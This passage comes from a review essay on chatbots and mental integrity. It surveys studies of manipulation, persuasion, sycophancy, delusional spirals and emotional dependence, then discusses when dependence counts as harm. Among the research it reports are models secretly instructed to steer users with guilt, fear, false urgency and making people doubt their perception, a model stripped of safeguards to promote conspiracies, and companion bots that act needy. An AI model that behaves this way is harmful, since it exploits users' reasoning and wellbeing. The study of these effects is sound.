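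If loyal friends have the same effect, a standard of mental integrity that condemned the chatbot's support would seem to condemn theirs too. The difference may be that people know their friends are biased in their favor and discount what they say, whereas many users think a chatbot is neutral.

### Instructing a chatbot to manipulate

An experiment could test bypassing more directly by telling a model to use tactics that undermine reasoning and measuring whether they make it more influential. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, which is similar to what philosophers of mental integrity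 mean by bypassing.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges to the model, which had a hidden instruction to push them towards one side. For half of this group, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. For the other half, they named no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

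Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking a small bonus on the fund they had chosen. The researchers explained at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

On public policy, the model instructed to use manipulative tactics was not much more persuasive than the one without those instructions, which suggests that the tactics were not powerful there. Both versions outperformed the cards on three of the four measures and did not differ significantly from each other, even though a language model that judged the transcripts found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from one version and 8.8% from the other. The instructed version was, however, more effective at strengthening people's existing preference for a fund and at getting people to switch supplements.

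Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual tactics. Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear tended to be less persuasive, which resembles the backlash against needy farewells. Conversations in which the model disparaged other groups, or made participants doubt their surroundings, tended to be more persuasive. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for how many they calculated, so later work would need to confirm them.

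Most of the model's persuasive power in this study therefore seems to have come from arguing one side in conversation, and the manipulative tactics added little. But even the version not instructed to use them pursued a goal that it hid from the participant, which would by itself count as manipulation under some accounts.

The results may also not apply to companion apps. The researchers didn't test companionship, romance or mental health, and someone discussing an invented fund with an unfamiliar chatbot has few feelings that the chatbot could exploit. Even within the study, the effects were strongest for investments and weakest for supplements, where the uninstructed model was sometimes less persuasive than the cards. Participants in India also usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US.

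### Political persuasion and conspiracy theories

The largest persuasion experiments also suggest that information matters more than psychological tricks. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of factual claims. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual increased persuasion only modestly. Personalisation may matter more in other settings. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

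*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about ten points. The chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence, and were far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any.

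How large these effects look depends on what chatbots are compared with. According to Tappin, who worked on the British experiments, chatbots have a consistently large effect compared with no persuasion and a smaller advantage over written text, and it is unclear whether they persuade people more than a video advertisement does.

People who change their minds because of factual claims are using their reasoning, but the claims may be false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Like the flattered novelist, a voter who believes a false statistic can complain of being deceived.

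Research on conspiracy theories shows how strongly reasons can influence belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation with some participants and discussed an unrelated topic with the others. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the first group relative to the second, and the effect remained two months later.

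This effect is larger and lasts longer than that of a farewell message that delays someone by a minute, but most people would say it is less troubling because the chatbot addressed the person's own reasons with claims they could check. In follow-up experiments by the same team, the effect largely disappeared when the chatbot had to argue without evidence.

The same method can spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) removed a model's safeguards and told it to argue for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief in the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. A corrective conversation afterward removed the new belief.

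That reversal suggests that the new belief had depended on the chatbot's false reasons, so it is some of the most direct evidence available on whether chatbots bypass people's reasoning.

### Real conversations

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto studied this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They looked for signs of what they called disempowerment potential, the possibility that a conversation would lead the user to a less accurate picture of reality, to value judgements that weren't really theirs, or to actions that went against their own values.

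An automated filter first removed conversations where the question was barely relevant, such as most programming help. A Claude model then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe, and the researchers checked samples of its ratings against human judgements. The model rated the potential for a distorted picture of reality as severe in roughly one conversation in 1,300. The figure was about one in 2,100 for value judgements and about one in 6,000 for actions. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

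These rates are low, but there are so many conversations that they could still represent many people. They also measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm. A transcript can show Claude telling a user that their partner is abusive and drafting the break-up message, but it usually can't show whether the user sent the message or would have ended the relationship anyway. The judge was also a model from the company under study, so it may share some blind spots with the model it was judging.

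Few of these conversations look like bypassing. Users often asked for the verdict or the script themselves and accepted it with little resistance. That is closer to delegation than to interference, though a person can delegate so much that little of their own judgement remains.

The study also used ratings that some users gave their conversations. Conversations with more disempowerment potential got above-average ratings. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's judgement or script, and some users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have acted on a false belief still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they continued to hold the belief.

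### Delusions

The most alarming reports concern users who became delusional during long conversations with a chatbot. It is clinically plausible that the chatbots contributed to the delusions, but there is very little causal evidence so far.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *Technological folie à deux*. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Suppose a user begins to suspect that colleagues are plotting against them, and a sycophantic chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user becomes more certain and writes with more conviction. Because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, its next reply supports the suspicion more strongly. An isolated user has few people around to interrupt this. People with psychosis may be at particular risk because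 they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

Two psychiatrists who co-wrote the paper say they have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at clinics in the UK. These observations are reason to investigate the problem, but they can't show that the chatbot caused the illness, because emerging mania may itself lead a person to talk to a chatbot all night. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to infer causality from anecdotal reports.

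They also ran a simulation in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This supports the claim that a model will adapt to a paranoid user in unhelpful ways. It is much weaker evidence about people, because a language model playing a paranoid person may be more suggestible than a real paranoid person.

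*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* studied the conversations of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote and in what order, which news reports usually don't. But these people were included because they reported harm, so their conversations can't show how common such harm is or what would have happened without a chatbot.

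It is also unclear whether a delusion of this kind involves bypassing the user's reasoning. The chatbot typically offers what look like reasons, such as confident confirmation that the user has noticed something real. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general knowledge in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious predicted the shift less well. That fits the idea that users defer to an apparent expert. In psychosis, however, the user's ability to test beliefs against reality may already be impaired, so they may have little control over how they are influenced by a reply that most people could assess and reject. Whether an influence bypasses someone's reasoning may therefore depend on the person as well as the message.

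### What the studies rarely measure

Nearly all of these researchers measured how much a feeling, belief or action changed. To decide whether the change violated a right to mental integrity, an evaluator would also need to know whether the person could notice and assess the influence, and whether they would still endorse the result later. Only a few studies include any of this information.

The evidence suggests that people don't reliably notice when a chatbot is influencing them. Participants could identify a manipulative farewell when asked to rate one, but they mistook agreeable political chatbots for unbiased ones. Telling people they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to help, since the disclosure made no difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users already know they are talking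 to a machine. They need to know instead that the machine is taking their side.

Researchers can test whether people are able to assess an influence by giving them new information and measuring again, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did with their corrective conversation. The farewell and sycophancy experiments described here have no comparable result. If Cheng and colleagues had told participants that the model took everyone's side, and participants had then become more willing to apologise, that would be good evidence that their reasoning was still working. If participants had stayed just as sure of themselves, something other than reasoning would have been sustaining their belief.

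Later endorsement is the hardest to measure, because the influence can produce the approval. Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, but they gave these answers immediately after it had told them they were right. The ratings of Claude conversations have the same weakness where false beliefs are involved. Endorsement is better evidence if it comes some time later, from someone who knows what the system was doing.

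Several of these studies could have measured, with little extra work, whether people change their minds back once they know a model has been steering them. Akbulut and colleagues ended every session with a video that explained the experiment and a quiz to make sure participants had understood it. But they recorded the final opinions before the video, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their minds back after seeing it.

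## Do chatbots make people emotionally dependent?

Chatbots can make people more attached to them, sometimes within a month. Researchers know much less about whether chatbots make people emotionally dependent, meaning that people rely on a chatbot for comfort or to manage their feelings and find it hard to cut back. Heavy users tend to be lonelier and to report more dependence, but lonely people also seek chatbots out, so it is difficult to tell what causes what.

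### Attachment, heavy use and addiction

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a much more central role in managing emotions. Suppose a student, a widower and an office worker each spend two hours a night on a companion app. The student writes adventure stories with it and stops easily when exams begin. The widower feels close to it and would be sad to lose it, but he still sees his friends and sleeps well. The office worker has tried to cut down several times, hides the habit from her partner and has started missing work.

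Psychologists define attachment more strictly than most people do. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists the four functions of an attachment bond in the classic theory. People want to stay close to the attachment figure, turn to it when distressed, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and feel distress when apart from it. The widower may meet some of these criteria, but finding a chatbot good company isn't enough to count as attachment. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite real harm. Only the office worker fits that description.

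Dolan was reporting on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram, a clinical psychologist, and Attila Szabo. They compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with these definitions and concluded that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People's involvement with the systems varied widely and did not follow a single path from warm feelings to a disorder. Some people could still be addicted. The review is not exhaustive, and the team had to reconstruct its selection of studies because the original search records had not survived.

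Yan (2026) reviewed 51 publications in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* and similarly argues that researchers should speak of dependence only when someone's control over their use is impaired or their life suffers. Yan judged that none of the 22 empirical studies provided strong evidence about causes, but graded them alone, and another reviewer might have disagreed in places. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, go further and question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful concept.

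*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that many questionnaires on chatbot dependence are adapted from older ones about smartphones or social media. Some may mix emotional dependence with practical dependence, which would make it hard to measure emotional dependence alone. A programmer who can't finish a job while ChatGPT is down and a person who can't fall asleep without talking to it might both agree that they feel anxious without it.

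Other questionnaires mainly measure closeness. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that covers emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. The widower could score highly on closeness and moral regard without having trouble stopping. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* uses a score that combines loss of control, distress at going without the chatbot, and one-sided intimacy, and warns against treating the score as a diagnosis.

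People may also misjudge their own use. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites research in which 92.9% of students showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Some of that gap may come from how broadly the researchers defined such behaviour, but it is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how they use chatbots.

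### What the MIT and OpenAI trial randomised

The best-known trial of dependence comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes how Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to have a particular type of conversation, for 28 days. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum.

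*Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the research on an app maker's website, reports that the features researchers assigned made no significant difference. But people who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and reported more emotional dependence at the end of the study.

Participants decided how much to use ChatGPT, so although the trial was randomised, it doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week. They feel lonely, stop going out and start talking to ChatGPT for an hour a night. Their answers would link heavy use with loneliness and dependence even if ChatGPT had no effect on them, or helped a little. Random assignment prevents this confusion only for the things that researchers assign.

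The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, as *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* notes, so it can't separate the chatbot's effects from other influences, such as seasonal changes in mood. The result for voice and text still suggests that a voice alone doesn't make people dependent within a month. But it provides little evidence about features that the researchers didn't vary, such as how hard the chatbot tries to befriend the user.

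### Does wanting a chatbot outlast liking it?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested that feature directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They started by distinguishing liking something (getting pleasure from it) from wanting it (being motivated to seek it out). The two usually go together, but people who gamble or use drugs can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

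Kirk and colleagues took Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking. Adding this pattern while the model runs makes it joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, confide in the user and show an interest in them. Subtracting it makes the model cold and formal. By adjusting the strength of the pattern, they made five versions, from very cold to very warm. Users find it hard to change this setting through conversation.

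In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm models compared with cold ones | Over the four weeks |
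|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Reliance on the model | 2.7 points higher | – |

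The warm models also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting had started to separate from liking. They acknowledge that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment grows. But their participants felt less understood as the weeks went on, so their attachment grew without the sense of being understood that usually justifies it.

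The results support that conclusion, but the separation was modest. People still found the warm models more engaging at the end, and about half of the narrowing in that gap came from people getting used to the cold ones. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. People might feel similarly sad at the end of an evening class, and someone can be sad that a conversation is over and still be able to cut down.

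What people talked about affected their reliance more than the model's warmth did. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. It was 8.6 points higher among people assigned to emotional topics than among those assigned to politics, and the gap widened over the month. One explanation is that a debate about politics produces little advice to act on, though participants rated the emotional conversations as less helpful than the political ones.

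Moderately warm models produced the most attachment and the highest ratings, while the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also placed 100 commercial and open models on the same warmth scale, where the warmest version was 1. The typical model from 2025 was already slightly warm, at 0.28, so the finding concerns ordinary assistants as well as companion apps.

Whether the model remembered earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. This is surprising, since a chatbot that remembers someone's problems should be better to talk to than one that forgets them. Perhaps five to ten minutes of use a day for a month is too little for memory to make a difference.

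Four weeks of chatbot use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological and social health. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes warm chatbots will make people less lonely, but it is far from enough to show that chatbots do harm.

### Heavy users and lonely users

Company data can show how common strong attachment is, but not what causes it. Phang and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. As Moen reports, a small number of people had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. The heaviest users, such as those in the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and said they socialised less.

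In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be more than a million people. The estimate depends on what the company counted as heightened attachment and on what people happened to write. It could miss people who never mention their habit to the chatbot, such as an office worker who also hides it from her partner.

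Surveying the same people repeatedly is more informative than surveying them once, because researchers can check which change came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their social use also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey.

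This could be a vicious circle, in which loneliness leads people to chatbots and chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn suspect that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. However, on a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected. If chatbots were crowding out friends, that measure should fall too.

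Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and "social purposes" included asking for advice on life decisions, which many people do without seeking company. But their result fits with Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers, which found that chatbot use and loneliness were associated in both directions, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*.

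When people confide in each other, their relationship usually deepens, partly because the confiding is mutual. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, and that this pattern was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) concludes from this that confiding in a chatbot makes people worse off.

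The pattern alone doesn't establish that conclusion. Someone whose marriage is collapsing has more to confide than someone who is content, and will probably be unhappier whoever they tell. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to confide in the chatbot or not, much as Kirk and colleagues assigned people to emotional or political topics.

### Relief from loneliness

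Experiments on short-term relief, which compare using a chatbot with not using one, are more favourable to chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and colleagues, includes several of these experiments. In one, which Tappin describes, the researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, chatting with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups, and did not fall significantly in the other two.

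In a week-long experiment that 922 people completed, those who talked to a chatbot every day were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days, according to Moen. In another experiment, talking to GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than writing in a journal did.

Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's performance did. People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help them, which makes it less likely that they felt better only because they expected to.

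The importance of feeling heard may help explain why short-term relief does not seem to lead to lasting improvement. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. If feeling understood is the main source of relief, a chatbot that works well on the first evening may help less by the twentieth. This is speculative, because the Kirk and De Freitas teams used different models and asked different questions, and De Freitas and colleagues say the longer-term effect on loneliness remains an open question.

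Chatbots built for treatment have also had some success. Tappin describes a trial in which people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used Therabot, a chatbot that experts trained to treat mental illness. After four weeks, their symptoms had improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. An earlier meta-analysis of 14 studies found that conversational agents moderately reduced loneliness, though Moen notes that most of the studies were tiny and at high risk of bias.

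Users often report benefits too. Dolan cites a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% said they experienced loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey would have missed people who had given up on the app, so it probably overstates how well Replika works for everyone who tries it. But it would be odd to dismiss these reports while accepting what heavy users say about their loneliness.

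### What the chatbot replaces

Tappin's objection to the sycophancy experiments also applies to loneliness, because a chatbot's effect depends on what the person would have done otherwise (the counterfactual). Similarly, a new drug that works better than a placebo may be no better than the existing treatment.

In the loneliness experiments, talking to GPT-3 looked beneficial compared with watching YouTube but made no difference compared with talking to a stranger online. De Freitas and colleagues didn't compare it with an evening with friends or family, which might well have worked better. The Therabot result has a similar weakness because the comparison group was on a waiting list, which may itself make people feel worse. But a waiting list is the right comparison for someone who faces months of waiting for a therapist.

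To judge whether chatbots make people worse off overall, researchers need to find out what chatbots are replacing, and for whom. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up the product for a while. Such experiments would be especially useful because they could also show who finds it hard to stop.

The alternative to talking to a chatbot can also change over time. As Tappin points out, once everyone uses chatbots, the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to a bot. Dependence can also change the alternative for a single person. On the first night, the chatbot might replace lying awake. Six months later, it might replace phoning a sister who used to call every week but stopped because her calls went unanswered. Every conversation could then be better than that night's alternative while the alternatives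 gradually get worse.

Someone judging a product also needs to compare it with other versions of the same product. Suppose a companion app makes an isolated man feel better than he would have felt alone, but also tells him it suffers whenever he logs off. He may still have a fair complaint if the company could have given him the same comfort without making that claim. Kirk and colleagues' trial is better suited to this question than a comparison with YouTube would be, because its participants all talked to the same model at different settings.

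### How attachment develops, especially in teenagers

Most of the research on teenagers relies on their own accounts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) examines 318 posts from a forum about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17, and compares their experiences with the usual signs of behavioural addiction. Some teenagers described stopping, commonly after they recognised that the chatbot was harming them, became more involved in offline life, or ran into new restrictions on the platform.

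A larger study by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, covers 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. The posts describe finding comfort, exploring one's identity and practicing for relationships. They also describe chatbots replacing other people, emotional dependence, and trouble at school and with friends.

These users felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the chatbot was artificial. The farewell experiments may therefore have found no effect of guilt only because participants had just met the companion.

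The posts can't show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, so they were bound to find troubled users. They also used a language model to identify likely teenagers from clues such as references to exams and parents. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those it attributed to teenagers were correctly labelled, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts.

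Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying how users become attached to general assistants. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that the shift from practical tasks to emotional support often takes only a few days. Private chat logs are hard to obtain, so the team is reading court documents from cases in which chatbots allegedly harmed people. It is also simulating long relationships between chatbots and artificial users, and hopes companies could eventually use such simulations to test systems before release.

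This work was still in progress as of November 2026. Court documents may show how a relationship changed over months, which a four-week trial can't. But they cover only the cases that ended badly enough for someone to sue. Simulations can cover any length of time, but a simulated user may not become attached the way a lonely person does.

### Which users and designs carry the most risk

People with few others to rely on seem to be at the greatest risk. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues found suggests this, as does a study Moen summarises, which surveyed 1,200 Chinese college students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, but they were also more anxious about social interaction, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The benefit was significant only among students who already had strong support from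 other people.

Anxiety about relationships also seems to matter. Dolan cites a study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they tended to see the AI as humanlike. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 users of AI companions to test whether loneliness predicts intimacy with the companion, and how insecure attachment and age affect that link. They surveyed each person only once, so their data can't show whether loneliness came before the intimacy.

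All of this evidence about who is at risk is correlational. A company can use it to decide which users to watch more carefully, but not to predict what will happen to a particular lonely person. The case for counting teenagers as at risk rests mostly on their stage of development and what they report themselves, since none of the trials described here enrolled minors as a study group.

The evidence about design is firmer because Kirk and colleagues assigned the designs at random. A chatbot that seeks a relationship with its user increases attachment without being more helpful, even if it does so only moderately. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* also warns about rewards for frequent use and about chatbots that seem to need daily visits, which could make users feel obliged to look after them. This is plausible, but the paper cites mostly surveys to support it. In one survey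 of 123 Replika users, those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The respondents came from online groups for fans of companion chatbots, where strong attachment is probably common.

The risk is therefore likely to be highest for lonely people who worry about rejection and make heavy use of a chatbot that acts warm and needy. No trial described here tested that combination, and none lasted longer than four weeks. The office worker who can't cut down has probably been using her app for much longer.

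## When is dependence, or the loss of a companion, a mental harm?

On most accounts of mental integrity, relying heavily on a chatbot becomes a mental harm only when it causes suffering or weakens a mental ability, and the change is big enough to matter. Losing a companion can plainly cause suffering, but it is less clear that a company violates its users' mental integrity by withdrawing one, because people who grieve are usually responding to a real loss.

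### How big does the change have to be?

Douglas's significance threshold combines the number and importance of the mental states affected with the size and duration of the change. He compares the importance of a mental state to the sensitivity of the information in a privacy breach. He gives the example of the belief that the scientific method is a reliable guide to the truth, which is important because it affects so much of a person's other thinking.

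For a chatbot user, the belief that their friends want to hear from them may be just as important. Someone who loses it may stop phoning people, turn down invitations and take a late reply as a rejection. A chatbot that slightly weakened this belief could do more harm than one that gave the same person a passion for jazz.

Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel object that the threshold is too hard to apply, partly because its criteria have no common scale. Suppose one app makes a user furious with their brother for an evening, and another makes them slightly more suspicious of everyone for ten years. We can use the criteria to explain why each change might matter, but not to decide which is worse or whether either is bad enough to count.

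Even with good data, it would be hard to judge whether dependence or loss is a mental harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm models made people modestly sadder when conversations ended. But how much that matters depends partly on how much each person identified with the feeling, which a company with millions of users can hardly find out.

Cassinadri mentions a way to drop the threshold. Every bypassing influence would count as significant, and only those that express a protected personal interest, such as wearing perfume, would be legitimate. A company would then have to justify the moving dots that suggest somebody is typing, even if nobody could show that they had much effect. Somebody would still have to weigh the company's interests against the user's, and Cassinadri leaves open how.

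The complaint that Douglas's criteria give no cut-off is correct, but the criteria are more useful for comparing two versions of the same product. Suppose a chatbot sometimes remarks on how rarely the user's friends call. If removing these remarks would protect an important belief without making the user worse off in any way, the designer has a good reason to remove them, wherever the cut-off lies.

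### Suffering and lost abilities

The office worker who hates her habit and can't cut down suffers phenomenological harm, because the habit distresses her. A man who used to calm himself after an argument by going for a walk might become unable to calm down until his chatbot replies. He has lost an ability, which is functional harm, even if the chatbot always replies and he never minds.

The two kinds of harm often occur together. Cassinadri notes that suffering can itself disable someone, as when anxiety about a chatbot stops a user from concentrating at work. Separating them is still useful because people generally know when they are suffering but may not notice an ability declining while the chatbot makes up for it. A questionnaire about distress would therefore not detect the harm to the man who no longer goes for walks.

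Both kinds also come in degrees, so the threshold problem arises again. A chatbot that forgets a user's birthday may upset the user for an evening, but hardly anyone would say it had violated a right.

### A contented user who has stopped seeing friends

Suppose Ines, a translator who works from home, used to have dinner with friends every Thursday. Two years ago she began talking to a companion app in the evenings, and she gradually stopped going to the dinners. She works and sleeps well, and she says, sincerely, that she is happier than before and doesn't miss the dinners. Suppose also that the app drew her in partly by bypassing her reasoning, with tender messages sent at unpredictable times. The remaining question is whether the app has harmed her.

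Ines isn't in distress, so there is no phenomenological harm. The app also does no harm under Zohny and colleagues' alienation account, because none of her wishes feel foreign to her. This conclusion has the merit of respecting her view of her own life. Plenty of people like solitude, and an evaluator who overruled Ines might only be imposing their own idea of a good evening on her.

However, Zohny and colleagues are concerned with influences that *reliably* lead to alienation. If the app left most of its users feeling that their attachment wasn't really their own, it might fail the test even though Ines is content.

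A deeper worry is that the app may have produced her contentment. If so, the alienation account perversely favors apps that change people more thoroughly, since those people are less likely to feel alienated.

But every preference has a cause. Ines's friends may have taught her to enjoy Thursday dinners, and nobody would call that enjoyment fake. So showing that the app caused her to approve of her new life isn't enough to show that her approval is fake. Cassinadri cites a more demanding test from the philosopher Carter. Under this test, an attitude isn't autonomous if it formed in a way that bypassed the person's mental capacities and the person can't give it up or weaken it.

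To find out whether she can reconsider, Ines could have someone explain how the company schedules the tender messages, then spend a month without the app and go to the dinners again. If she still prefers her evenings with the companion, her approval deserves a lot of weight, but if she is surprised by how much she missed her friends, her earlier contentment was poor evidence. She should probably wait until the end of the month to decide, because the first week after giving up any strong habit is likely to be unpleasant.

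It also helps to compare the change with what Ines cared about before. Cassinadri treats a change in someone's personality as authentic if it is continuous with their core values and commitments. If Ines always found groups tiring, her new life may suit her better. If friendship used to matter to her more than anything, the change needs more explanation. This comparison can't be decisive, since people sometimes change their values for good reasons, for instance after having a child.

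On a functional account, it matters whether Ines has lost an ability or just stopped using it. A French speaker who moves to Leeds may hardly speak French for a year, but could pick it up again within days. If Ines could still go to a wedding, follow a conversation among six people and apologise after saying something tactless, she has kept her social abilities. If other people now exhaust her because they interrupt and disagree, she has probably lost some of that ability. This approach compares her with her earlier self, so it doesn't require a definition of normal social ability.

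In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest that such a loss could happen if a companion that is always amiable, even towards a hostile user, makes people less tolerant of friction in their relationships with humans. They leave this hypothesis for others to test. The survey that linked Chinese students' support from chatbots to later social anxiety is consistent with it, but anxiety isn't the same as a lost ability.

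The functional account can also lead us to condemn too much. A monk in a silent order may become worse at conversation, but few people would say the monastery has violated his rights. Likewise, if Ines knew that her evenings with the app might weaken her social abilities, she could have been entitled to accept that risk. We can use the account to identify a harm, but whether the harm violates her rights depends on what she agreed to.

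Knox and colleagues define a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By this definition, the app may have harmed Ines even though she is happy, if a better companion would have given her the same pleasant evenings without affecting her friendships.

The difficulty is that one can nearly always imagine a better product. Knox and colleagues limit the definition by not counting a failure to benefit someone as a harm. An app would therefore harm Ines if it talked her out of her dinners, but not if it only failed to encourage her to go. An evaluator still has to decide what makes her better off overall. If the measure is her own satisfaction, the evaluator again has to worry that the app produced it.

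Knox and colleagues also distinguish what people want now from what they want to want. Selling a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit satisfies the first kind of desire and frustrates the second. The distinction explains what is wrong in the office worker's case, because she wants to use her app less, but it doesn't help with Ines, who has no wish to change.

### The case for dependence

People depend on many things without losing their autonomy. Someone who can't read without glasses can still choose what to read. A driver who relies on satellite navigation may get worse at finding the way without it but visit more places. Relying on a tool can make a person less independent in one area while giving them more control over their life as a whole.

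This view has supporters in the debate about AI, including Nicole Vincent and Meg Price, whose October 2026 article in *AJOB Neuroscience* is called "The Agential Harness: Dependence on AI Does Not Threaten Autonomy" (listed on The Philosophy Paperboy).

The examples show that dependence isn't a harm in itself. But a companion can change what Ines wants from an evening, whereas spectacles don't change what their wearer wants to read. Friends can do that too, but they also get tired and make other plans, and a good one would probably worry if Ines stopped seeing anybody else.

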